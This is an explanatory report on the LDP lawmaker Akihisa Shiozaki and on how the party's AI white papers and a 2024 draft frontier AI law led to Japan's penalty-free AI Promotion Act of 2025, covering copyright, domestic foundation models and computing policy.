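# Akihisa Shiozaki, the LDP's AI white papers and Japan's AI Promotion Act

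## Who is Akihisa Shiozaki, and what part has he played in Japan's AI policy?

Akihisa Shiozaki is a Japanese lawyer and politician who has sat in the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), since 2021. He belongs to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the country's main ruling party. In 2023 he helped run the party's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team), a group of lawmakers who wrote the first of the LDP's AI "white papers". These papers are proposals from the party to the government and have no legal force.

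When the team began its work, Japan governed AI mainly through soft law, meaning guidelines and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. A March draft of the LDP's first AI white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), noted that hard law, meaning statutes and rules the state can enforce, applied to AI only through legislation for separate fields such as medicine and transport. The lawmakers were mainly concerned with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. The question of how much hard law such models need recurs from the 2023 paper to the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first general AI law, which contains no penalties.

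### A crisis lawyer in the Diet

Shiozaki came to AI from law and business. The McCain Institute, an American think tank, says in its profile *Akihisa Shiozaki* that he has a law degree from the University of Tokyo, a master's in international policy from Stanford and an MBA from the Wharton School. He was also a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Office in 2006 and 2007, during Shinzo Abe's first administration.

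As a lawyer, Shiozaki handled corporate crises. WebX's *Akihisa Shiozaki*, a speaker page for a Tokyo technology conference in July 2023, gives the fullest account of this work: the investigations into manipulation of the LIBOR and TIBOR interest rates, a global recall by a Japanese maker of car parts, a case of trade-secret theft in the semiconductor industry, and the defence of a foreign drug company under government investigation in Japan. He also represented the former chief executive of Olympus who exposed that company's accounting scandal. In 2017 the Asian Legal Awards named him compliance and investigations lawyer of the year. None of this was technical work on AI, but much of it concerned how large companies behave when questioned by regulators in several countries at once, which is reasonable preparation for writing about AI rules.

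Akihisa Shiozaki inherited a safe seat, Ehime 1st district, which covers the city of Matsuyama. His father, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, a former health minister, had held it since 2000 and retired before the 2021 election. Akihisa won it that year with 60.8% of the vote against one opponent. His share fell to 54.0% in 2024, when he faced three opponents, and recovered to 60.4% in 2026.

By July 2023, less than two years after he entered the Diet, Shiozaki was "Secretary General" of both the AI project team and its sister team on web3 (online services built on blockchains), according to WebX. A machine-translated summary of a CNET Japan report from the same summer, which nishio posted online as *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, calls him the AI team's "executive director". Both are usual English translations of *jimukyokuchō*, the head of a party body's secretariat, which was probably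 his Japanese title. The holder ranks below the chair and typically arranges the hearings, deals with the ministries and oversees the text to completion.

According to the McCain Institute, Shiozaki has also been Parliamentary Vice-Minister of Health, Labour and Welfare, a junior government post, and is now a vice chairman in the party's organisation for Diet affairs, which handles parliamentary business with the other parties. The institute gives no dates for the health post, but WebX did not mention it in July 2023, so he presumably took it up after that. He had left it by the time the institute wrote, after the 2025 act. He could therefore have held it in April 2024, when the AI project team published its second white paper. If so, he was a member of the government to which the party was addressing its proposals. It is safer to treat the 2024 paper as the party's work and to credit Shiozaki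 personally only with what he said or did under his own name.

### How the project team worked

The LDP set up the team on 3 February 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, attributed the decision to fear within the party that the government was moving too slowly. Japan had updated its 2019 national AI strategy every year through 2022, but the party found that for 2023 the government planned only a chapter in its general innovation strategy instead of a new edition.

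Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, chaired the team. It belonged to the party's Headquarters for the Promotion of a Digital Society, under Takuya Hirai. Between 3 February and 23 March, the team held seven hearings, which the LDP listed in an annex to its draft.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | AI policy in Japan and abroad | Cabinet Office; Digital Agency; the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe |
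| 17 February | A strategy for Japan | Yutaka Matsuo, University of Tokyo; Kazuto Ataka, Keio University and Z Holdings |
| 22 February | Regulation | An association of AI contract-review firms; Digital Agency |
| 3 March | Progress, risk and governance | Joichi Ito, Chiba Institute of Technology; Kojin Oshiba, Robust Intelligence |
| 14 March | Data and computing power | Hiroaki Kitano, Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Toru Nishikawa, Preferred Networks |
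| 17 March | ChatGPT; "personal AI" | Microsoft Japan; Koiti Hasida, University of Tokyo |
| 23 March | World trends | Ren Ito, Stability AI |

Companies that build or sell AI make up a good part of this list, alongside academics and officials. Robust Intelligence, whose co-founder spoke about risk and governance, was an AI security company. The list includes no consumer groups, trade unions or organisations of artists and writers. The hearings were also quick, and the draft white paper is dated 30 March, one week after the last of them.

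The party acknowledged "great help" from a working group of five outsiders in organizing the issues and drafting the text. Four were lawyers: Sanbe, Atsushi Okada, Keiji Tonomura and Masaharu Koyano, who ran the group's secretariat. The fifth, Takuya Kudo, worked for the consultancy McKinsey.

The McCain Institute calls Shiozaki the "lead author" of the 2023 paper. As the team's secretary general, and a practising lawyer until shortly before, he would have been an obvious person to write it. But Taira is the only lawmaker the party named in the draft as responsible for it, and the institute's description comes from a speaker's biography, which the speaker usually supplies or approves. The evidence supports calling Shiozaki one of the paper's main organisers, but it doesn't show which passages or ideas were his.

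The same caution applies to the institute's statement that he played a "central role" in the Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Promotion Act. The Hiroshima process was a negotiation between G7 governments, begun under Japan's 2023 presidency, that produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Act was a government bill. The institute does not describe what he did in either. He did give a public overview of the Hiroshima process, together with the party's own proposals, at a Tokyo conference in the summer of 2023, as nishio recorded.

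### From party proposal to government policy

A project team has no authority of its own, so its text first has to pass the Policy Research Council, the LDP body that approves party policy. After the council approved the AI paper and a companion paper on web3, Taira announced on social media that both were now LDP policy. nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* includes his post and a translation of the party's notice. On 9 May 2023, just over three months after the first meeting on the AI paper, the two project teams submitted the papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his official residence.

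The LDP had asked for a new national AI strategy and a single body to direct AI policy. That same spring, the government reorganised an existing council of advisers into a new AI Strategy Council under Matsuo, while an AI Strategy Team coordinated the ministries at working level, as the Japan Science and Technology Agency reported in *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023). Kishida attended the council's first session.

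The new council drew on people the party already knew. By 26 May it had produced a provisional list of issues, the AI Strategy Council's *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), which names its eight members. Three of them had worked with the LDP's project team within the previous four months. Matsuo and Kitano had spoken at the party's hearings, and Okada had helped to draft its white paper. Ideas could therefore pass from the party to the government without anyone formally adopting the white paper. How much the paper itself changed is harder to tell, because ChatGPT's popularity and Japan's turn in the G7 chair were also pushing the government towards AI policy, and Matsuo and Kitano held their views before either body asked for them.

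The party has been less reserved about its influence. In its second white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the LDP's project team called the first one the beginning of everything and the "big bang" of AI in Japan. The team also claimed in the summary edition, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), that the government had carried out most of the 2023 proposals or was doing so. This is the party's own assessment, and "or was doing so" could include proposals that were far from complete. In June 2025 the government's advisers were still discussing AI as one part of the year's innovation strategy. A separate national plan, the AI Basic Plan, came only in December 2025, more than two and a half years after the party had asked for a new strategy.

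There is better evidence that officials read these papers. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications circulated the LDP's 2024 white paper as reference material for a meeting. The immediate source of the AI Promotion Act, however, was the government's own AI Strategy Council. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, told its members in June 2025 that the government had based the bill on their interim report of that February, according to the meeting's minutes, *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Matsuo still chaired the council, and Okada was still a member.

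The party's AI policy bodies have changed in name more than in structure. In May 2026 an AI and web3 Subcommittee, in the same digital headquarters and under the same Policy Research Council, issued the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). Akinai (2026) reported in *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合* that Hirai still led the headquarters, which now had "AI" in its title, when it met in October 2026. Taira had become head of the party's cyber headquarters by November, when Kuramae and Ito (2026) interviewed him for *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）*. Shiozaki's present party post is in Diet affairs, but he still speaks about AI policy and reporters still ask him about it. Kwaak (2026), in *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, described him as an "architect" of the LDP's policy.

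### Sam Altman in Tokyo, April 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came to Tokyo on 10 April 2023, eleven days after the date on the party's draft and a month before the paper reached Kishida. It was his first trip abroad since the launch of ChatGPT. Italy had just temporarily banned the chatbot over privacy, and other European countries were considering measures of their own. Japan was due to host the G7's digital ministers at the end of the month and its leaders in Hiroshima in May, so Altman was visiting the government that would chair the first big international discussion of his product.

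Altman met Kishida first. The chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said the two men discussed the technology's progress, merits and risks, including those to privacy and copyright, according to a Reuters report in Arab News Japan, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). Altman told reporters afterwards that he had explained both the advantages and the disadvantages of ChatGPT, LatestLY reported, citing the Kyodo news agency.

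In the government's response, Matsuno said that Japan would consider using tools such as ChatGPT in government offices if concerns about privacy and cybersecurity were resolved. Three days earlier, Taro Kono, the minister for digital transformation, had said that AI could contribute greatly to reforming how officials work, but that machine-generated falsehoods made it difficult to introduce soon. ChatGPT had recently wrongly identified Kono as the prime minister, according to Asia News Network's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*.

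Altman then held a separate meeting at LDP headquarters, where he said he hoped Japan would play a part in both adopting AI and making rules for it. Reuters did not name or quote any of the lawmakers who took part, so its report has no account of the meeting from Shiozaki.

Altman said publicly that he was considering opening an office in Japan with expanded services, and that he wanted to improve OpenAI's models in Japanese language and culture. "We'll be back soon," he said, according to the Taipei Times. His offer on language matched a request in the LDP's March draft, in which the party had complained that foreign models had too little knowledge of Japan and proposed supplying them with suitable Japanese data.

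OpenAI opened the promised office in Tokyo a year later, on 14 April 2024, as OpenAI (2024) announced in *Introducing OpenAI Japan*. It was the company's first in Asia, and Tadao Nagasaki became president of the Japanese business. The same day, OpenAI gave local companies early access to a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese. It said the model translated and summarised Japanese text better than GPT-4 Turbo, its general model, and ran up to three times as fast. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own product. It reported no comparable test of how well the model understood Japanese culture, which was the other half of Altman's offer.

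## What did the 2023 white paper propose, and how did it treat home-grown models and copyright?

The white paper that the LDP completed in April 2023 called first for a new national strategy and a single body to lead it. It also asked for more computing power and data in Japan, wider use of AI by officials and companies, and a fresh look at regulation. On home-grown models, it recommended building on foreign systems while continuing basic research in Japan. On copyright, it asked only for guidelines. The Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023), an English summary, lists the recommendations in five parts. The party explained its reasoning at greater length in the March draft.

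### The five parts

The party based its case for a new strategy on evidence that Japan was falling behind. The Swiss business school IMD had ranked Japan 29th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness, and last on some measures, including the use of data. The United States planned to spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for AI, and Britain £900 million on computing. In footnotes to the March draft, the party added that Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of the previous year's papers at CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, against 45% for Chinese authors and 21% for American ones. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% in the United States.

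These figures show a lag, but they are only loosely related to language models, the paper's subject. CVPR covers image recognition, a field in which Japanese companies had competitive technology, according to the same draft. The adoption survey covered AI of every kind. The party still concluded that the government should immediately write a new strategy and appoint a "command tower", the usual Japanese term for a body that directs policy across ministries.

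The second part covered the resources needed to build AI. The party cited research suggesting that foundation models improve sharply once training uses 10^22 to 10^24 calculations, an amount few Japanese companies or laboratories could afford. It proposed expanding shared public computers on the model of the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), run by a national research institute, and supporting the design of advanced chips. It also wanted ministries and local governments to archive their data in a form developers could use. For example, Japan's universal health insurance had produced excellent medical records, but incompatible formats prevented anyone from combining them.

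The party wanted the government to run pilot projects that would show results quickly. Its examples included drafting ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, checking application forms for mistakes and answering the public's questions about rules. A specialist team would help ministries adopt AI tools. Applicants for "super city" special zones had to offer advanced services in about five fields, and the party wanted to loosen the rules so that a town with one or two good uses of AI could qualify.

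The recommendations for business were milder. They included a study of how foundation models would affect each industry, help for small firms moving their systems to the cloud, retraining, and a chief digital officer in every organisation above a certain size. The party also suggested guidelines, "if needed", on how companies should govern their use of AI.

### Why the party questioned soft law

The fifth part, on regulation, was the largest departure from existing policy. Since 2019 the government had relied on soft law to avoid holding back innovation. In the March draft, the party wrote that advances in foundation models were changing the assumptions behind that policy. It said that people were using AI across borders, and that a wide gap between Japan's rules and those under discussion abroad would probably isolate the Japanese market. It predicted that the risk of deliberately choosing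 a framework quite unlike those of Europe and the United States would eventually outweigh the benefit.

The party asked the government to study foreign rules and consider measures, "including" legal regulation, in three fields:

- **Serious violations of human rights.** The draft's examples included crime, state surveillance, invasion of privacy and the exploitation of children or disabled people.
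- **National security.** Here the party listed military uses, cyberattacks, leaks of technology, disinformation and imported AI products that spy on their users.
- **Interference in democracy.** Foreign meddling in elections was one example. Others were deepfakes of politicians and floods of machine-written comments on bills.

The party asked for legislation to be examined but did not draft any or recommend penalties. Its list covered things that people, companies or states might do with AI, but not a system acting against its developers' wishes. The party also did not propose special duties for the most capable models. In the same part of the paper, it asked for faster deregulation, including easier use of regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test a service under relaxed rules. It also warned that statutes alone could not keep up with AI and needed to be supplemented by guidelines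 and technical standards.

The argument about isolation depended on the Liberal Democratic Party's belief in 2023 that the EU and the United States were moving towards compatible laws. By May 2026 the party was describing the United States as deregulating advanced AI while Europe put its AI Act into operation. With no common Western framework to join, fear of isolation had become a weaker reason for Japan to legislate.

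### Should Japan build its own foundation model?

The experts the project team consulted largely agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model in the short term using only domestic resources. The party therefore put applied work first in its March draft. It recommended that Japanese companies build products on leading foreign models, or in partnership with their makers, and learn from doing so. It also called for continued investment in basic research, partly to train young engineers, because a country that only used foundation models would lose the ability to make them.

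Shiozaki took the same position that summer when he said of plans for a "Japanese ChatGPT", "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore," according to the translated headline that nishio posted. The *Yamato* and its sister ship were the heaviest battleships ever built. The Japanese navy commissioned the *Yamato* in December 1941, just as aircraft carriers were making such ships obsolete, and American carrier aircraft sank it in April 1945. In Japan the ship often stands for a huge, costly national project built for outdated needs. The comparison suggests that a giant state-backed rival to ChatGPT could use up scarce money and be out of date by the time it was ready.

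The government was keener on domestic capability. In 2023 it planned to strengthen Japan's ability to develop generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *Japan's draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023*. Its advisers shared part of Shiozaki's worry. JST, the national science agency, reported the view that Japan should sustain its ability to develop large language models but could not do so through a conventional national project. Under the normal budget cycle, officials request money in the summer and start the project the following year, which is too slow for this technology.

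The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) later proposed using public funds for a Japanese version of ChatGPT. According to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site, some members of the ruling party called the idea reckless because Japan lacked the resources to compete with American and Chinese companies, and the ministry dropped that goal. In January 2026 Shiozaki told reporters that Japan was not trying to compete head-to-head with models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. He expected Japanese models trained for specific uses to complement foreign general-purpose ones, Kwaak reported.

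One of the two main arguments for a domestic model is that it can better understand the country's language and customs. Asia Times described this view, and the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* made a similar case for the government's own AI service. The agency planned to test models from five Japanese companies in that service and to include a Japanese cloud provider in the trial. But foreign developers can also train on Japanese text, as OpenAI did with its customised GPT-4 in 2024, so language alone does not make a Japanese developer necessary.

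The other argument, about dependence, is harder to answer. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw its product, and its government can restrict exports. METI may have given up on a Japanese ChatGPT, but in December 2025 its minister called competitive domestic AI crucial for both industry and economic security. That same month, Dataconomy (2025) reported a plan for about ten firms, including SoftBank, to set up a company that would build Japan's largest base model, with five years of financial support from the state.

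In its 2026 white paper, the Liberal Democratic Party proposed "AI sovereignty" as the goal, rejecting both "made-in-Japan fundamentalism" and full dependence on others. By this it meant enough control, operating ability and bargaining power across the whole chain of AI production, from chips and electricity to models and applications. The party said Japan should be able to replace a supplier or keep working through a disruption in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. Elsewhere, Japan could use the best technology in the world. The party also wanted Japan to become hard for others to do without. Japanese firms held 28% of the market for chip-making equipment, second to the United States, and 78% of the market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used in making chips.

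Shiozaki's own view is similar. He was secretary-general of the subcommittee that issued the paper and played a central role in compiling it, according to News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy*. Digital Today reported that in May 2026 he prioritised autonomy, and that the party's digital headquarters was leaning towards a wider choice of suppliers rather than a wholly domestic system. Having more suppliers protects Japan if one company fails or changes its terms, but protects it less if most of the best suppliers are American and the US government restricts them all at once.

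The Liberal Democratic Party acknowledged that general-purpose models might eventually replace specialised ones, so it wanted to develop and deploy specialised models quickly. It also supported a METI project on models for robots and other machines, with a 2026 budget of ¥387.3 billion. It wanted the project to produce a base for AI agents by 2027 that would match the top models on a widely used index. That goal is hard to reconcile with a policy of not competing head-on. The project may differ from the *Yamato* in purpose, since the model would serve Japan's factories and robots, but it still aims for frontier performance.

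Since then the government has put more emphasis on strengthening Japan's own AI. In June 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind* (2026). In November the government decided to declare that Japan aims to be a leading AI nation after the United States and China, and to rely less on other countries' AI. An LDP meeting broadly approved an outline of the plan, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

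### The dispute over copyright

Japan's copyright law is unusually generous to AI developers. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. The article lists data analysis as an example. AI training usually qualifies because the developer extracts statistical patterns from works rather than reading or viewing them for their own sake. The exception covers commercial developers as well as researchers. It does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it.

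Parliament passed this provision in 2018, before image generators and chatbots were widely available. In August 2023, four bodies representing Japan's newspapers, magazines, book publishers and photographers objected in a joint statement to how it worked for generative AI. They said that the exception was unclear and that developers could profit from training without paying creators. They said large amounts of machine-made content could then make creative work hard to sustain. They also warned that models might be trained on pirated copies and that users might unknowingly infringe copyright.

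The LDP said little about copyright that spring. In the March draft, it treated copyright as a question of how to interpret existing law, separate from government regulation. It asked the government to consider guidelines that would promote AI, prevent abusive use and help Japan's content industry grow. The party did not mention Article 30-4 by name or propose to amend it.

A panel under the Agency for Cultural Affairs published the guidance in March 2024 as *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The document is not binding on courts, but it narrowed the apparent freedom. A developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression in particular works has a purpose of enjoyment as well as analysis, so Article 30-4 does not cover the training. The exception for unreasonable harm can apply when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It can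 also apply when a developer gets around technical blocks on a website whose owner appears likely to sell such a database in future.

The panel gave artists less help on style. Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a model does not infringe merely by imitating an artist's general manner. A model's output is a separate question from its training. A generated picture can infringe if it is similar to an existing work and derives from it, and the model's training on that work will normally count as evidence of derivation.

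By 2026 the party's concern had shifted towards what the models produce. It cited a foreign video generator that had spread content resembling famous Japanese works. Foreign companies had made some improvements in response to requests from the government or the party, but Japanese rightholders had rarely gone to court. The subcommittee also heard from a wider range of people than the 2023 team had, including a copyright-clearance association and groups concerned about AI imitations of voices. TikTok briefed it on Seedance 2.0, a video model made by TikTok's parent company.

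The party still did not propose changing Article 30-4. It wanted the Cabinet Office to ask companies whose services often produce infringing material to prevent such output and to explain what data they had trained on. Officials could then issue guidance or advice under the AI Promotion Act. The party also proposed model licensing contracts, research into ways of sharing revenue with creators, and a study of what stops rightholders from enforcing their rights. It was willing to discuss new binding legislation on imitated voices. The subcommittee made these proposals collectively, and the party did not attribute any to Shiozaki personally.

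Licensing would pay creators who agree to license their work, and better enforcement would help those whose work reappears in a model's output. Neither gives creators a general right to refuse the use of their work for training or to be paid for it, so the publishers' main complaint of 2023 remains unresolved.

### Which proposals did the government carry out?

The government eventually met the request for a strategy and a body to lead it, but the Cabinet did not adopt the first AI Basic Plan until 23 December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026). In 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party still called the need for stronger central coordination "even more pressing" and asked the government to more than double the staff of its AI policy office.

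Of the white paper's proposals, the one on computing power has most clearly been carried out. The education and science ministry, MEXT (2024), described a programme that let developers of language models reserve 40 to 80 nodes of ABCI for up to 60 days. The government has also approved subsidies of up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies to expand computing for AI, according to the OECD's *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). Progress on data has been slower, and in May 2026 a bill to open government records to private AI developers was still before the Diet.

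Officials now have their own AI service, GENAI, which the Liberal Democratic Party expected to reach about 180,000 government employees in the first half of fiscal 2026. Japan issued national AI guidelines for businesses in April 2024 and revised them in March 2025, according to a timeline by the American think tank CSIS (2025). The education ministry issued provisional guidelines on generative AI in schools in July 2023.

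Guidelines alone have not made AI use widespread. The party reported in 2026 that fewer than 10% of companies with under 100 employees used AI, and that Japan ranked 54th of 55 countries in an OECD comparison of AI use in schools. The proposal to consider binding rules took longer and led the party to draft its own law.

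## Why did a plan for a binding frontier AI law become an act without penalties?

In February 2024, the LDP's doubts about soft law from the previous year led to a draft law for frontier models with inspections and penalties. Fifteen months later, the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which has neither. The plan changed mostly in the second half of 2024, while the government was preparing its own bill. By the end of that year, American voters had re-elected Donald Trump, who opposed his predecessor's AI rules, and the LDP had lost its majority in the lower house. Several people who worked on the draft also worked on its replacement.

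### The draft law of February 2024

Five outsiders in the AI project team's working group wrote the draft: the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024) outlines a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI" in slides rather than legal text. The five presented it to the lawmakers on 16 February as volunteers, so it was not yet party policy.

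The group argued that Japan was becoming the exception. The EU had provisionally agreed on its AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. China already had rules for generative AI. The US Commerce Department had just proposed reporting rules, backed by criminal penalties, for cloud companies involved in training powerful models.

The group described two ways Japan could suffer if it alone had no law. In one, something goes wrong with a large American company's model. The company deals first with American and European regulators, who can demand details, while Japan waits for whatever the company chooses to share. In the other, a developer from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers its model in Japan, and the government cannot find out enough about its training data or security to judge the risk. The group was more concerned with making sure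 that Japanese officials could learn about dangerous models than with banning them.

The state would designate developers of foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The group did not intend to cover small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), a law firm's newsletter. Each designated developer would have seven duties:

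1. Test AI for especially high-risk areas, both in-house and with outside testers, for example by "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and the government.
3. Invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. Encourage third parties to find and report vulnerabilities.
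5. Adopt a way of telling users when a service involves generative AI.
6. Publish the model's capabilities and limits.
7. Promote research on the risks of AI to society.

The group took these from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government in 2023. It left out an eighth, on developing AI to address society's greatest challenges. The leading American developers had therefore already promised to do most of what the law would require, but the law would give Japan a new power to check that they did it.

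The government would define the duties only in general terms. Companies or industry bodies would then write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model, because they could keep up with the technology better than legislators could. Japan's law on large digital platforms already used this arrangement, known as co-regulation. An obvious weakness is that companies help set the standard that the state holds them to. The group left open whether other interested parties should have a say in the codes of conduct.

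Developers would report regularly to the government or to a third party such as Japan AISI. Officials would review the reports, publish their findings and ask for corrections. Officials could also demand further information and inspect a developer's premises if it failed to meet its duties or if an incident occurred. Companies that broke the rules or disobeyed orders would face financial or criminal penalties.

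The group left much undecided, including the size of the penalties. It had not chosen a measure of scale, although it mentioned the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It had not settled whether the state should designate developers on its own initiative or require them to come forward, or how to punish those that failed to do so. It also left open whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan, an important gap because most frontier developers were foreign.

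### What the party kept in April 2024

In its second white paper, dated 11 April 2024, the LDP based its policy on voluntary action. Companies would assess and reduce risks themselves, following the government's AI Guidelines for Business. But for models that posed extremely large risks, the party asked the government to create the "minimum necessary" legal framework, drawing on the working group's ideas. The party attached the outline of the draft law as an annex.

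This was weaker than adopting the draft, because the party didn't commit to the seven duties or the penalties. It told the government to work out the law's scope in light of developments abroad, and to consider whether existing laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars needed revision. As in 2023, the party warned that rigid rules would fall behind the technology, but it also wrote that regulation need not conflict with innovation, because people are willing to use AI in an environment they consider safe. The same paper set the goal of making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country, which later became the government's main argument for a light law.

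The government at first seemed to be moving in the same direction. In May 2024 the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Team recommended new rules for large foundation models, according to the lawyer Hiroki Habuka in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. Habuka knew the party's discussions at first hand because he had briefed its project team that February for the AI Governance Association.

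### How the government changed course

The Cabinet Office's AI study group began work on 2 August 2024. It published a draft interim report on 26 December and the final version on 4 February 2025, according to the chronology in Fukuoka (2025), *AI新法を読み解く*, a law firm's commentary. The study group rejected regulating only large foundation models and said any future regulation should depend on a system's actual risks, not its size. It preferred to rely on existing laws for each sector and voluntary measures by companies. It proposed a new law, but only to create a central policy body and to let the government gather information, including on serious incidents, without legal sanctions.

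Habuka gave several reasons for the change. The EU was worrying that its rules had gone too far, and Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. The risks of AI were complex, and methods for assessing the safety of advanced models were still limited. The LDP had also lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass.

The timing suggests that Trump's repeal mattered less than some of the other reasons. It came in January 2025, after the study group had published its draft. In November 2024, officials had prepared a briefing on the bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's draft laws. The briefing, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024), described a law devoted to promoting AI, with a national strategy and a headquarters whose names were still blank. The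 basic design was therefore in place by the month of the American election. Trump's victory may have made the government more confident in that design, but the repeal cannot have produced it.

The lost majority is also only a partial explanation. It made any contested bill risky, but the opposition might have accepted penalties. The limits of safety testing explain more, since officials cannot easily punish a company for failing a test that experts do not yet trust. But this applies mainly to the testing duty, because companies can protect model weights and report known risks without a mature science of evaluation.

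Officials did not simply overrule the party, since three of the draft's five writers, Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, sat on the government panels that dealt with the interim report. Taira, who had chaired the project team, was by then digital minister. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he thanked the panel members at the meeting of 4 February and said that Japan's aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country would not change.

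### The bill in the Diet and Shiozaki's part

The Cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor as prime minister, had faced questions in the Diet about DeepSeek, a Chinese model whose answers described islands controlled by Japan as Chinese territory. CSIS reported that he had replied that the government would speed up work on a law allowing it to give guidance first and take stronger measures if that failed.

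The lower house's Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 18 April. The LDP, its partner Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and the Japan Innovation Party, voted for it. The Communists and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025).

The committee also adopted a resolution on how the government should apply the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025). In it, the committee asked the government to promote research on alignment, which is work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and aims, and to take stronger action against deepfake pornography, especially involving children. The House of Councillors repeated the request on alignment in its own resolution. Such resolutions have no legal force, so they added no duties for developers.

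The upper house passed the bill on 28 May with the support of the same four parties and the Democratic Party for the People (The Japan News, *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on the new headquarters and the AI Basic Plan followed on 1 September.

Shiozaki's part is difficult to establish. He was not one of the draft's five writers, and the McCain Institute's mention of a "central role" is too vague to show that he helped write the law. Neither the draft nor the white paper includes a statement from him on why a law should have no penalties, so this section takes the case for light rules from the government and his party.

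### What the Act does

Most of the Act's 28 articles concern what the state must do. The prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of every cabinet minister. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan for the Cabinet's approval and coordinates the ministries. It can request documents from public bodies but can only ask private companies for help.

Article 13 requires the government to prepare guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, the state collects information about AI at home and abroad, analyses cases in which improper development or use has violated people's rights, and considers countermeasures. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article gives the state no power to enter a company's offices or compel the company to hand over documents.

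Article 7 is effectively the only provision directed at companies (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026). It covers businesses that develop or provide AI products and services, as well as those that use AI in their work. They should try to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the legal think tank FPF, understates the second duty by describing it as one to "endeavor to cooperate". In Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), that softer wording applies to citizens and research institutes but not to a business's duty to cooperate. The difference is small in practice, because a business that refuses faces no penalty.

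The working group had asked about foreign companies. The Act does not mention them, but discussions in the Diet indicated that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

| | February 2024 draft | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of large foundation models | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
| In-house and outside safety testing | Duty in especially high-risk areas | No specific duty |
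| Sharing risk information | Duty | General duty to cooperate with the state |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Duty | No specific duty |
| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | Duty to encourage it | No specific duty |
| Telling users about generative AI | Duty | Transparency as a general principle |
| Publishing capabilities and limits | Duty | Transparency as a general principle |
| Research on social risks | Duty on developers | The state studies harmful cases |
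| Supervision | Regular reports, reviews, inspections | Investigation, guidance and advice |
| Penalties | Financial and criminal, amounts undecided | None |

The Act applies to far more companies than the draft would have, but requires much less of them. It partly addresses the concern about information raised in the draft, since officials now have a legal basis for asking a developer about an incident, though they still cannot compel an answer.

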